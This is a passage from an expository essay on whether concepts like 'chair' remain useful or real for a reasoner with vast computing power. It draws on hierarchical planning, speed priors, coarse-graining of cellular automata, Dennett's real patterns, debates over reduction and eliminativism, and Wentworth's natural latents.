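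Abstraction saves even more time when several agents plan at once. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, showed that it can then reduce search time from linear to logarithmic. In the 27-step example, nine agents could do the nine bottom searches simultaneously, so planning would take only as long as three searches, one for each layer, though the total work would be the same.

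These results assume that the robot can fill in each part of the plan without disrupting the others. That may not hold in practice, for example if the storeroom door is locked. Suppose each part fails half the time. If the robot can redo only the part that failed, the work doubles on average. If every failure means starting again from the beginning, a plan with four parts takes 16 attempts on average, and one with 40 takes about a trillion. So layers help only if mistakes in one part don't spread to the others, which is the reductionist's point about errors again.

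The comparison with 10¹² paths also assumes that a planner without subgoals examines every path. *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990) studied a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Abstraction reduced the search exponentially compared with breadth-first search, which covers all the possibilities. The reduction compared with depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck, was smaller and depended on how much backtracking the puzzle required.

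Subgoals can also lead to a longer route than necessary, whereas a search through every path in order of length finds the shortest. A reasoner can use abstraction and still look for the best solution by solving a simplified problem that ignores some constraints, then using the length of that solution to guide the full search. The simplified problem can itself be simplified, and so on. But Valtorta (2018) showed that searching through such a hierarchy does not, in general, reduce the work of finding optimal solutions. Layers are more likely to help a reasoner that will accept any good plan.

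### Charging for running time

Solomonoff induction ignores how long programs take to run. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) objects that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. If slow programs were given less weight, would programs with a concept of chairs be favored?

Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the running time to the length of the program:

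*Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p, x)*,

where *p* is a program that prints *x*, *l(p)* is its length in bits and *t(p, x)* is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps has a total of about 120, and a 110-bit program that runs for 100 steps has a total of about 117. The longer program wins, although it would lose if only length counted.

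Schmidhuber's *speed prior* uses the same idea to assign probabilities. It comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases, and in each phase gives a program half as many steps for every extra bit of length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant with a simpler formula, in which each program has the weight

*2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ / t(p, x)*.

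The sequences that no program can print within *t* steps have a total probability of at most 1/*t*. If some program prints the observations, programs whose running time grows faster than that program's eventually have a negligible share of the weight.

For chairs, the effect is small. If a program that treats a chair as one object runs 10²⁶ times as fast as one that tracks every atom, that speed offsets about 86 bits (log₂ 10²⁶) of extra program length on Levin's measure. Speed alone would therefore not justify a general template for chairs that takes 4,000 bits. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, the same speed advantage would justify only 43 extra bits because, as Filan and colleagues showed, that prior in effect counts a program's length twice.

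In the example of the camera in the room, a 6,000-bit program that tracks objects led for 11 hours before a 16,000-bit physics program overtook it. If the laws are classical, and the physics program takes one step for every Planck-sized cell of the observable universe at every Planck time since the Big Bang, it takes about 10²⁴⁶ steps. This adds a penalty of only about 800 bits, so the physics program would take over less than an hour later.

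Quantum mechanics may change this completely. With the best general methods known, the number of steps an ordinary computer needs to simulate interacting quantum particles grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each of the 4 × 10²⁶ atoms in a chair doubled the running time, the physics program's running-time penalty would be 4 × 10²⁶ bits. Saving 0.01 bit per frame, the program would need billions of times the age of the universe to catch up. A quantum computer would avoid most of this penalty, so whether the concept of a chair stays in the leading program could depend on whether the measure counts steps on an ordinary computer or a quantum one.

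An article from Serious Science presents the speed prior as a reasonable way to turn limits on resources into prior probabilities, and applies it to the history of the whole universe. That makes sense if whatever produces the universe has limited computing power, but a slow reasoner is no evidence that the world is easy to compute. The predictors that Filan and colleagues studied are also far too slow to use. Computing their own variant takes doubly exponential time in general.

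A person about to sit down has a deadline, which is a stricter limit than one based on the logarithm of running time. A faster computer can finish more programs before the deadline, and some of those may not use the concept of a chair. If so, more computing power reduces the person's reliance on the concept, but this doesn't mean the concept has become wrong or that a better program has replaced it.

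### Processes without a shortcut

All of these savings depend on a shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural systems have none. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can work out its state after *t* steps with much less effort than running all *t* steps. Doubling the computing power lets us predict such a process only about twice as many steps ahead, so one might conclude that no abstraction layer can help.

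Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argued that this conclusion is too strong, because people rarely want to know every detail. They studied the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

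The researchers divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for a way to replace each block with one coarse cell. In the notation used earlier for an abstraction layer, they required

*S(f(x)) = f(Tᴺ(x))* for every starting row *x*,

so that one step of the coarse rule *S* gives exactly the same result as running *N* steps of the original rule *T* and then coarse-graining. No approximation was allowed. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed there only because they could not search large enough blocks. The number of ways to sort blocks into two colours is about 65,000 for blocks of four cells, but over four billion for blocks of five.

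Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only when all three are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges at a steady rate. Changing one detail of rule 146's starting pattern can have effects that spread without limit in space and time but leave the coarse pattern unchanged. The coarse rule also takes about a ninth of the computation, because it needs a third as many cells and a third as many steps.

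Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic, with black cells for cars and white cells for empty road. A car moves forward if the space ahead is free. No single cell is a jam, but grouping cells in pairs gives three coarse states that correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a traffic jam. These states follow an exact rule of their own.

Some systems allow layers of abstraction without end. Under the cellular automaton rule 105, pairs of cells follow rule 150, pairs of those pairs follow rule 150 again, and so on. Ten layers up, one cell represents 1,024 original cells, and one step covers 1,024 original steps. Each layer gives exact answers to the questions that can be stated in its terms, so dropping one would not improve accuracy. But each layer loses the ability to answer finer questions.

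There are fewer useful layers than the figure of 240 rules suggests. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general method can answer some questions about its long-term behaviour. One of its coarse-grainings turns black only for a certain block of five cells that the rule can never produce, so the coarse row stays white after the first step. This layer is exact, but it shows only that an impossible pattern does not appear. Other coarse-grainings of rule 110 keep its complicated behaviour but simplify it much less. With blocks of 12 cells, the researchers could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible states, or about 28 per cent.

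They also argue that almost all cellular automata have an exact coarse-graining at a large enough scale. If something similar is true of the physical world, any reasoner can use layers of abstraction, whatever its resources. Whether it does depends on what it wants to know. It has to run the original rule to find the colour of one particular cell in an irreducible system, but not to find where the traffic jams are.

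### The same task or a larger one

The disagreement between the reductionist and the critic depends heavily on whether the task stays the same as computing power grows. A computer that examines a billion paths a second can search all 10¹² paths of the 12-step plan in 17 minutes. If the robot can wait that long, it no longer needs subgoals. But if its owner uses the new computer to plan the removal of a whole office, the robot needs more layers than before.

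| Quantity | Effect of more computing power | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | Usually rises, as in the shop | The price of information |
| Fineness | Rises where a difference affects a decision | The price of information; state abstraction |
| Number of layers | Can fall for the same task, but rises as plans get longer | Hierarchical planning |
| Reliance on the concepts | Falls for the same task, unless the detailed calculation remains out of reach | Deadlines and running time; irreducibility |

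A reasoner can also work at several levels at once. To find out whether a chair with a cracked leg will hold, an engineer can simulate the wood around the crack in detail and treat the rest of the chair as a rigid body. With a faster computer, the engineer can simulate more of the chair in detail, which makes the concept of a rigid body less important for that chair. But the engineer may instead use the extra computing power to test 1,000 more chairs in the same way.

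### What software layers are for

The critic cited programming as evidence that layers of abstraction grow with resources. A program on a web page may run inside a browser, which relies on an operating system, which controls the hardware. But some of these layers may save work for programmers and not for the machine.

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and an optimising compiler often copies the contents of a small function into every place that uses it. This removes a boundary that was there to help the programmer, and the finished program runs faster without it. Programmers also accept layers that slow the machine down. The same calculation can take tens of times as long in an interpreted language like Python as in C, but many people use Python because their own time costs more than the computer's. In these cases, cheaper computing lets programmers use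 extra layers but doesn't create the need for them.

Other layers remain while the program runs. An operating system stops programs from overwriting each other's memory, and network protocols let machines from different manufacturers exchange data. These layers exist because many parties share the same equipment, and a single reasoner with a computer to itself might not need them.

Software also illustrates the reductionist's worry about treating a layer as self-contained. Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that claims about how well a program will perform are flawed if they leave out the hardware, because the hardware determines what the program does. In 1994, owners of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it occasionally divided numbers incorrectly. A faultless program could still give the wrong answer, and nobody could find the reason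 by reading its code.

The history of software is weak evidence about a reasoner that only runs its model, but better evidence about one that has to find the model first, because writing a program is also a search. If there were ten choices for each of 12 lines, there would be 10¹² possible programs, but someone who could test four three-line pieces separately would have to consider only 4,000 candidate pieces. That saving does not depend on the programmer being human, so a powerful reasoner might use more and more layers to design its models, then compile most of them away before running the result.

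## Whether a concept one could do without is still about something real

If a reasoner compiles the concept of a chair away before it runs its model, nothing in the finished program stands for a chair. In the 2014 thread, the reductionist concluded from this kind of dispensability that "chair" is only a label and that the base level alone is real. Written out, the argument is short:

1. An ideal reasoner could predict everything that happens without the concept of a chair.
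2. Therefore, the concept is only a labelling device and stands for nothing real.

The premise is about a reasoner and the conclusion is about the world, so the argument needs another premise to connect them. This *linking premise* is that if a reasoner could predict everything without a concept, the concept stands for nothing real.

The linking premise, that a concept one could do without is not about anything real, proves too much. Suppose two particles lie on a line at positions *x₁* and *x₂*. One reasoner records the positions, and another records the midpoint, *m = (x₁ + x₂)/2*, and the separation, *d = x₁ − x₂*. Each can work out what the other knows, since *x₁ = m + d/2* and *x₂ = m − d/2*. A reasoner who has either pair can therefore do without the other, so by the linking premise none of the four quantities is real.

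A defender could exempt the base level, but would then simply be assuming that only the base level is real. The philosopher W. V. Quine had a more principled version, that we should believe in whatever our best overall scientific theory has to refer to. He thought that this theory would need only physical objects and sets. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a 2024 paper on how the sciences fit together, Ladyman replies that this means disbelieving in almost everything scientists study, including most of physics. Physicists also agree that their most basic theories are incomplete, so for now the list of real things would be empty.

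It would be just as bad to say that every well-defined concept picks out something worth calling real. Daniel Dennett made up the "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he ever lost. It has a precise location, but nobody will learn anything from it. We need a test that chairs might pass and the lost sock center would fail.

### Patterns as short descriptions

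Dennett (1991) proposed such a test in *Real Patterns*. He wanted to know whether beliefs are real, but he began with printed dots. A program printed six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so the rows together formed five black squares. The program then changed some dots at random, and in one frame it changed so many that nobody could see the squares.

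Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Sending a frame of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the frame shows squares with only nine dots wrong, describing the squares and listing the exceptions is shorter. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the nine exceptions takes about 90.

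If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions takes about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the frame dot by dot. But a code that uses the fact that exceptions are a minority needs only about 730 bits, so the squares are still a real pattern. When half the dots are wrong, knowing about the squares saves nothing.

The method of description has to work for any frame, so it isn't enough to name the six frames A to F and send a single letter. A system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long.

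The lost sock center fails the test because mentioning it doesn't shorten a description of anything else. A chair passes because giving its shape once and then reporting where it is takes far fewer bits than listing every atom's position at every moment.

### Gliders

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three of them are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it is off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it can predict the grid's future perfectly, as Laplace's intelligence could in the real world.

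A *glider* is a group of five "on" cells that changes shape and, every four steps, returns to its original shape one cell further down and one to the right. To find where it will be after 4,000 steps, we divide by four and get 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right. Applying the rule to every cell of a grid just large enough for the journey takes about four billion updates. Even a program that updates only the 25 cells in and around the glider needs 100,000 updates.

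No cell moves, and within a few steps the glider consists of entirely different cells. At the level of gliders, however, things travel, collide and disappear. Players speak of "eaters", which can destroy a glider in four steps and then return to their original shape.

The shortcut works only if nothing hits the glider. Effects spread by at most one cell per step, but over 4,000 steps, debris that starts thousands of cells away can reach the glider and break it. Anyone who divides by four has to check a large area first or accept some risk. People accept the same sort of risk when they sit on a chair without inspecting it.

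The reduction in computation can be much larger. Conway's rule allows a grid to contain a general-purpose computer, and Dennett cites an estimate that one able to copy itself would take about 10¹³ cells. If such a computer is playing chess, somebody who realises this can predict the pattern by looking for a good move instead of updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times.

### What the Martians miss

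The linking premise has been used against minds as well as chairs. Dennett credits one such objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in a passage of his essay "True Believers" reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. The objection imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict people from physics alone. They know the closing Dow Jones average days ahead, but they never think of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. If they can do without beliefs and desires, perhaps these exist only from the point of view of an observer with human limitations.

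Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compared the order to a spark plug, because nobody understands an engine without realising that different plugs will fit the same socket. Chairs are interchangeable in the same way. A host can replace an oak chair with a steel one without disrupting dinner, but not with a chair that has a sawn-through leg.

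He also imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

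The Martians would probably miss the pattern only if they never looked for it. They could run more simulations to find out what other finger movements would have done. With unlimited computation, they could also try every way of grouping the results and keep those that give short, reliable rules. But this helps Dennett, because a pattern that Martians could find is not a product of human limitations.

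### Whether the observer makes the pattern

Dennett tied patterns to observers. He wrote that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and that recognition depends heavily on the viewer. People no longer notice anything regular in one of the noisier frames when it is converted into a string of hexadecimal digits, though the bits are the same. But he argued that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns people cannot, and that such patterns "would be there all along". Whether a pattern shortens the description does not depend on the viewer.

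The case is harder when two people use different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does much more work. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones replies that betting on an illusion would have left him broke. Dennett thought both patterns were real. He contrasted them with the patterns astrologers believe they see, which he said nobody has got rich by betting on.

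He even allowed that two people could interpret someone's behaviour differently, do equally well over the years, and still disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle who is right. Two furniture catalogues might likewise draw the line between chairs and stools in different places and be equally useful. A reader could then choose either one, but whether a catalogue is useful doesn't depend on the reader's choice.

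The philosopher Mark Richard pressed Dennett on whether physical descriptions could replace talk of beliefs. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) granted that some unimaginably long but finite list of physical conditions would predict exactly as well as talk of beliefs does. He thought this showed very little, because such lists also exist for "herbivore" and "haemoglobin", and those words describe real patterns. By then he had stopped calling his view instrumentalism, the doctrine that a concept is only a tool for prediction.

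Dennett also argued that the long list leaves something unexplained, using a riddle from his book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. A wire connects two black boxes. One button on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and another button makes a green light flash. The signal is long and different every time, and scientists who trace each one can't see what all the "red" signals have in common. The explanation is that each box contains a large store of facts in its own language. One button sends a statement that the first box counts as true, the other sends one that it counts as false, and the second box translates the statement and checks it against its own facts. A being that predicts every flash from physics would notice the regularity but couldn't explain it without thinking about what the signals mean.

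A host may invite a visitor to sit by saying "take a seat" in English or in French, or by pointing, and the chair may be oak or steel. The particles move differently each time, but the visitor nearly always ends up on a chair. A complete physical record of one visit explains that visit, but not why the others end the same way.

### The square peg

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed this point about explanation. In Putnam's example, a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. The obvious explanation is that the board and the peg are rigid and the peg's diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is too wide for the round hole.

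One could also compute every possible path of the peg's particles and find that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it buries the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation also covers pegs of brass or ice, and would still hold if physicists were wrong about what matter is made of.

Fodor made a similar argument for whole sciences. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque. Every payment is a physical event, but no law of physics singles out exactly these things, so physicists couldn't state the economists' laws in the terms of physics.

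Jaegwon Kim answered that the lower level does all the causing. When a chair holds somebody up, the forces between its atoms are enough to do it. Its being a chair contributes nothing more, unless the same effect has two sufficient causes. Kim also turned the variety of materials against Fodor. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we learn little about nephrite by testing jadeite. If chairs are like jade, we learn nothing about plastic chairs by testing oak ones.

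The comparison with jade is the weaker part of this reply. People design chairs to hold weight and throw out those that don't, whereas nobody selected the two minerals for sharing hidden properties. The fact that oak chairs hold weight is therefore some evidence that plastic ones will too. Dennett described regularities like this, which last because selection or good design preserves them, and thought philosophers had tended to overlook them.

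Kim's point about causes is harder to answer. One response is to ask what makes a difference to the effect. Ladyman gives the example of a gas whose pressure rises because its temperature rose. Every change in temperature is also a change in the motion of the molecules, but most details of that motion make no difference to the pressure. Dennett's example is a sign in a restaurant window offering a free lunch. It draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean matters much more than its colour or lettering. We could likewise rearrange a chair's atoms in countless ways and it would still hold the sitter, as long as it stayed a sound chair.

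Kim could accept all this and reply that it shows which description is informative, not that the chair adds any force to the forces between its atoms. He would be right, but to conclude that the chair isn't real, we would also need to assume that real things must add something to what their parts do. Kim himself did not apply his argument to everything large. He accepted that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its parts can. Ned Block objected that if physics has no bottom level, and causal power always belongs to the level below, then nothing causes anything at any level.

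### Particles arranged chairwise

Some philosophers argue that there are no chairs. Ladyman recalls in *Weak Physicalism and Special Science Ontology* that the physicist Arthur Eddington had already presented the conflict between common sense and physics as a conflict between two tables. The philosophers' arguments don't depend on what an ideal reasoner could predict, so rejecting the linking premise doesn't answer them.

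In 1979 Peter Unger argued that carefully removing one atom from a chair never makes the difference between there being a chair and there being none. But if we repeat this often enough, we are left with a single atom, which is certainly not a chair. Unger concluded that there was never a chair to begin with.

Peter van Inwagen, in *Material Beings* (1990), asked when several things make up a larger thing. Touching is not enough, because two people who shake hands don't create a new object. He concluded that things make up a larger thing only when their activity constitutes a life. On this view there are cats and people, but where we think there is a chair, there are only particles "arranged chairwise".

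Trenton Merricks, in *Objects and Persons* (2001), added an argument about causes. When a baseball breaks a window, its atoms acting together are enough to break the glass. A baseball that existed in addition to them would add nothing to the effect, so Merricks concluded that we have no reason to believe in it. He made an exception for people because he thought their conscious decisions have effects that their atoms alone don't account for.

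These arguments are strongest together. Anyone who believes in the chair as well as the particles has to explain where the chair begins and ends, why these particles form an object when two people shaking hands do not, and what the chair does that its particles don't. Someone who believes only in the particles has none of these problems and expects the same observations.

That isn't quite right about the first problem, because Unger's argument applies just as well to "arranged chairwise". Taking away one atom never seems to stop the others from being arranged chairwise. The argument shows that the word is vague.

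Some philosophers, including David Lewis, accept that any things whatever form an object. On that view, the two people shaking hands do make up an object, but nobody has any reason to name it. Amie Thomasson replied differently in *Ordinary Objects* (2007), arguing that anyone who understands the word "chair" can infer from "there are particles arranged chairwise" that there is a chair. The chair is then not an additional thing that a philosopher could deny while accepting the particles. This also answers Merricks, because the chair holds the sitter up through what its atoms do, not as a second support alongside them.

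Another reply comes from philosophers who want metaphysics to follow science. Van Inwagen wrote that, apart from where a chair's parts are and which belong to which, the only questions he could understand about its structure are for "carpenters, chemists, and physicists". In the symposium *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), Paul Humphreys quotes this and objects that the answers of chemists and physicists are much richer than a theory of parts and wholes. Ladyman makes the related point that even a solid keeps its shape only because its electrons and nuclei constantly interact. A heap of sawdust in the shape of a chair would have its parts in roughly the right places, but it would collapse if someone sat on it.

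Even if the eliminativists are right, they still use the concept of a chair to say which particles are arranged chairwise, and whether particles are arranged that way doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Van Inwagen thought that a person who says there are two chairs in the next room is normally saying something true, as people do when they say that the sun has moved behind the trees. Merricks thought such statements false but nearly as good as true. On either view, people who call something a chair are conveying something about the world.

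### Levels of the map

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, defends a form of reductionism that is easy to confuse with eliminativism. In *Reductionism* (2008), he describes meeting a man who said he had been a naval gunner and claimed that gunners must use Newton's mechanics to aim artillery because relativity would give the wrong answer. Yudkowsky told him that relativity might take too long to calculate but would always be more accurate. The man insisted that Newton's laws govern things moving at the speed of shells. Yudkowsky replied that if this were true, the man could publish it and win a Nobel Prize.

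For a shell that travels 20 kilometres at 800 metres a second, relativity changes the result by roughly a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. But the gunner was still mistaken about the world, because he treated the choice of a convenient calculation as a change in the laws.

Yudkowsky's example is a Boeing 747. A computer model of how it flies may contain nothing that stands for a quark. In principle, an accurate model could also contain only elementary particle fields and forces, leaving the facts about the wings implicit. He concludes that different levels of description belong to the map and not the territory, which has only the most basic level.

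This claim is weaker than saying that wings don't exist. Yudkowsky denies that physics has separate laws or causes for wings, but he accepts that the basic facts determine where wings are. Dennett could agree with both points.

There is more disagreement over what makes a good map possible. One commenter on the post objected that something in the real world must make the simpler map workable. A mapmaker can pick any coarse-graining, but whether it gives an error-free abstraction layer depends on the base-level law. Under Conway's rule, gliders travel undisturbed across an empty grid, while under most other rules the same five cells would do something else. People can choose whether to talk about gliders, but the rule determines whether gliders keep their shape. The claim that "levels belong to the map" is therefore true if it means that people choose their descriptions, but false if it means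 that the territory doesn't affect which descriptions work.

### A stricter test

Dennett's test is easy to pass, since any saving at all makes a pattern real. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), which McAllister quotes in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026). Under their definition, a real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data it was found in. It must also have an encoding that takes less computing than the full list of data, and no physically possible device may be able to make the same predictions from another real pattern that takes even less. Ladyman and Ross measure computing by *logical depth*, roughly the time needed to produce something from its shortest description.

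Ladyman and Ross keep a link between being indispensable and being real, but they consider only "physically possible" predictions, meaning those that could be made from a position that physics says somebody could occupy. This rules out a Laplacean reasoner, because nothing inside the world can record and compute every atom of it. The fact that such an imaginary being could do without the concept of a chair is therefore no evidence that chairs aren't real.

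McAllister objects that this relies on current physics to decide what is real, when the test was supposed to tell us what the world contains. He also thinks the definition would arbitrarily count only one pattern in any set of data as real. The height of the sea, for example, shows several patterns. The Earth's rotation raises the surface at the equator about 20 kilometres above its level at the poles. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides and currents add smaller differences. But the definition seems to count all of these as real, because nobody could predict the tides from the Earth's bulge.

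He concludes that every pattern is real, because any data can be split into any pattern we like plus a remainder, and something in the world must have caused each part. He argues that only convention could make a particular level of noise the cutoff for real patterns. But one level seems not to depend on convention, because a pattern that gets half of the new dots wrong in Dennett's frames does no better than a coin toss. If every pattern were real, chairs would be too, but so would any arbitrary grouping of atoms, and calling chairs real wouldn't distinguish them from those groupings.

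In the 2010 symposium, P. Kyle Stanford raises a different worry about Ladyman and Ross. They hold that theories predict successfully because they describe the structure of the world, and he suspects that this explanation only restates the success. The worry is weaker for chairs than for many things, because the strength of the bonds between their atoms explains why sound chairs keep holding people.

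Chairs have an advantage over gliders on the stricter test. Ladyman points out that a glider shows up only in the cells of its grid, while scientists expect a real object to show up in several independent ways. People can see a chair, bump into it or weigh it. He counts tables among the everyday objects that have at least some properties belonging to the scientific picture, and the same should be true of chairs. Ladyman and Ross would not accept the argument that chairs are obviously real, because they reject intuition as evidence in metaphysics, according to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

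All this supports the concept "solid object of this shape" better than it supports "chair". The case for "chair" has to come from its use in predicting what people do. People put six chairs round a table, carry one in when a guest arrives, and offer a visitor a chair when the floor would support the visitor just as well. A device that used only "solid object with a flat top at knee height" would predict much of this behaviour wrongly, and no physically possible device could predict it correctly by following every atom in the house and its occupants.

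## Whether independent reasoners would arrive at the same concepts

Anyone who has to predict what dinner guests will do has a reason to use the concept of a chair. The harder test, set by the reductionist in the 2014 thread, is whether two supremely powerful model-builders would come up with "chair" independently. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is an attempt to say when reasoners should agree in this way. The hypothesis is that the information about a system that is relevant to things far away from it fits into a brief summary, and that many kinds of mind, built in different ways, settle on roughly the same summaries.

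Either claim could be true without the other. A few numbers might summarise a gas even if most minds took no interest in gases, and creatures with similar brains might agree on concepts that summarise nothing of wider importance.

Wentworth does not expect every mind to have every concept. People on a tropical island, for example, may never form the concept of snow. But he expects the available concepts to be clearly separate from one another. He doubts that there is an endless range of natural concepts that each differ very slightly from "tree". On this view, a mind's senses and purposes affect which of the available concepts it forms, but not which concepts are available.

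### Two conditions on a summary

To prove anything about this, one has to say exactly what a good summary is. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do so for *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Take two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, such as two well-separated regions of a gas. A latent variable *Λ* is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

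- *Mediation*: once *Λ* is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so that *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*.
- *Redundancy*: each part is enough on its own to work out *Λ*, so that *Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)* for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*.

The first condition ensures that the summary includes everything the two parts share, and the second ensures that it includes nothing else. A complete list of the molecules in the first region meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody could reconstruct that list from the other region. The bare fact that the container holds a gas meets the second but not the first, because measuring the temperature in one region would still give us new information about the other. For a gas in equilibrium, temperature comes close to meeting both.

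### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model that gives probabilities for *X₁* and *X₂*. Alice's model explains them with a latent *Λᴬ* and Bob's with a latent *Λᴮ*, and the two latents may look nothing like each other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of *X₁* and *X₂*.
2. *X₁* and *X₂* are independent given *Λᴬ* in Alice's model, and independent given *Λᴮ* in Bob's.

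Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent over *X₁* and *X₂*.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent does not determine its value. Somebody who knew Bob's latent could then work out Alice's latent from *X₁* and so learn something new about *X₂*. The second assumption rules that out, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. In the other direction, Bob can use the whole of *X₁* as his latent, since knowing all of *X₁* leaves nothing more to learn from it about *X₂*. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of *X₁* and, by the same reasoning, of *X₂*, which is the redundancy condition.

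Real summaries seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. For redundancy, the error *ε_red* is how much uncertainty about Alice's latent remains after somebody has seen only one part. For mediation, the error *ε_med* measures how far the two parts are from being independent given Bob's latent. Somebody who knows Bob's latent then has at most

*ε_med + 2 × ε_red*

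bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

The theorem is weaker than the hypothesis in three ways. It doesn't prove that a natural latent exists, and many pairs of variables have none. It puts no limit on how hard it is to compute Alice's latent from Bob's. It also allows Bob to use a complete list of atoms, in which case he has Alice's concept only implicitly, as in the room simulation that has no variable for chairs. The theorem guarantees that concepts can be translated, but not that both reasoners will form them.

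Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument for that further step. A natural latent is the smallest summary that meets the mediation condition, so a mind that can't store or transmit everything has a reason to use it. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, which makes it useful to a mind that can't rely on any single observation. Both reasons depend on the mind's limits, so they wouldn't apply to the supremely powerful builders in the reductionist's test, who would have as little use for the concept of temperature as for the concept of a chair.

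### Two thousand coin flips

A biased coin shows how the conditions work in practice. Suppose that all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, and somebody flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Anyone who knows the bias can learn nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It also nearly meets the redundancy condition. For a coin that is close to fair, the proportion of heads in one batch gives the bias with a standard error of

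*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016*.

No finite number of flips determines a coin's bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for the median of a batch, which shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. Before any flips, there is one bit of uncertainty about the median. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. Nearly all of that comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of a half, where the two batches may have different medians. By the general formula, anyone who knows the bias then has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and a more careful calculation halves this bound.

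How finely people can divide the biases depends on the number of flips. If two people round their estimates to the nearest tenth, each estimate carries about 3.4 bits, and knowing one leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about the other. If they round to the nearest hundredth, they will usually disagree, because the rounding is finer than the standard error. Two people who have seen different samples can therefore share a coarse concept without sharing a fine one.

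With only three flips, each treated as a separate part, there is no natural latent. A single flip has two outcomes, so the bias can't be learned from it, and nothing that can be learned from it is enough to make the other two flips independent.

### One chair

For a particular chair, let *X₁* be the left half and *X₂* the right half. The halves share a position and an orientation, which someone who knows the chair's shape can work out from a small piece of it. If they measure five centimetres of one leg to within a hundredth of a millimetre, they know the leg's direction to about one part in 5,000 and can locate the top of the backrest, a metre away, to within about 0.2 millimetres. Once the position and orientation are known, the small vibrations of the two halves are roughly independent. The six numbers that describe the position and orientation are therefore close to a natural latent over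 the halves.

The chair's shape is different, because the left half doesn't reveal the shape of the right half unless the chair is symmetrical. But the chair has the same shape at noon and at six o'clock. If *X₁* is the whole chair at noon and *X₂* is the whole chair at six, either one reveals the shape, and most other details of one have little to do with the details of the other.

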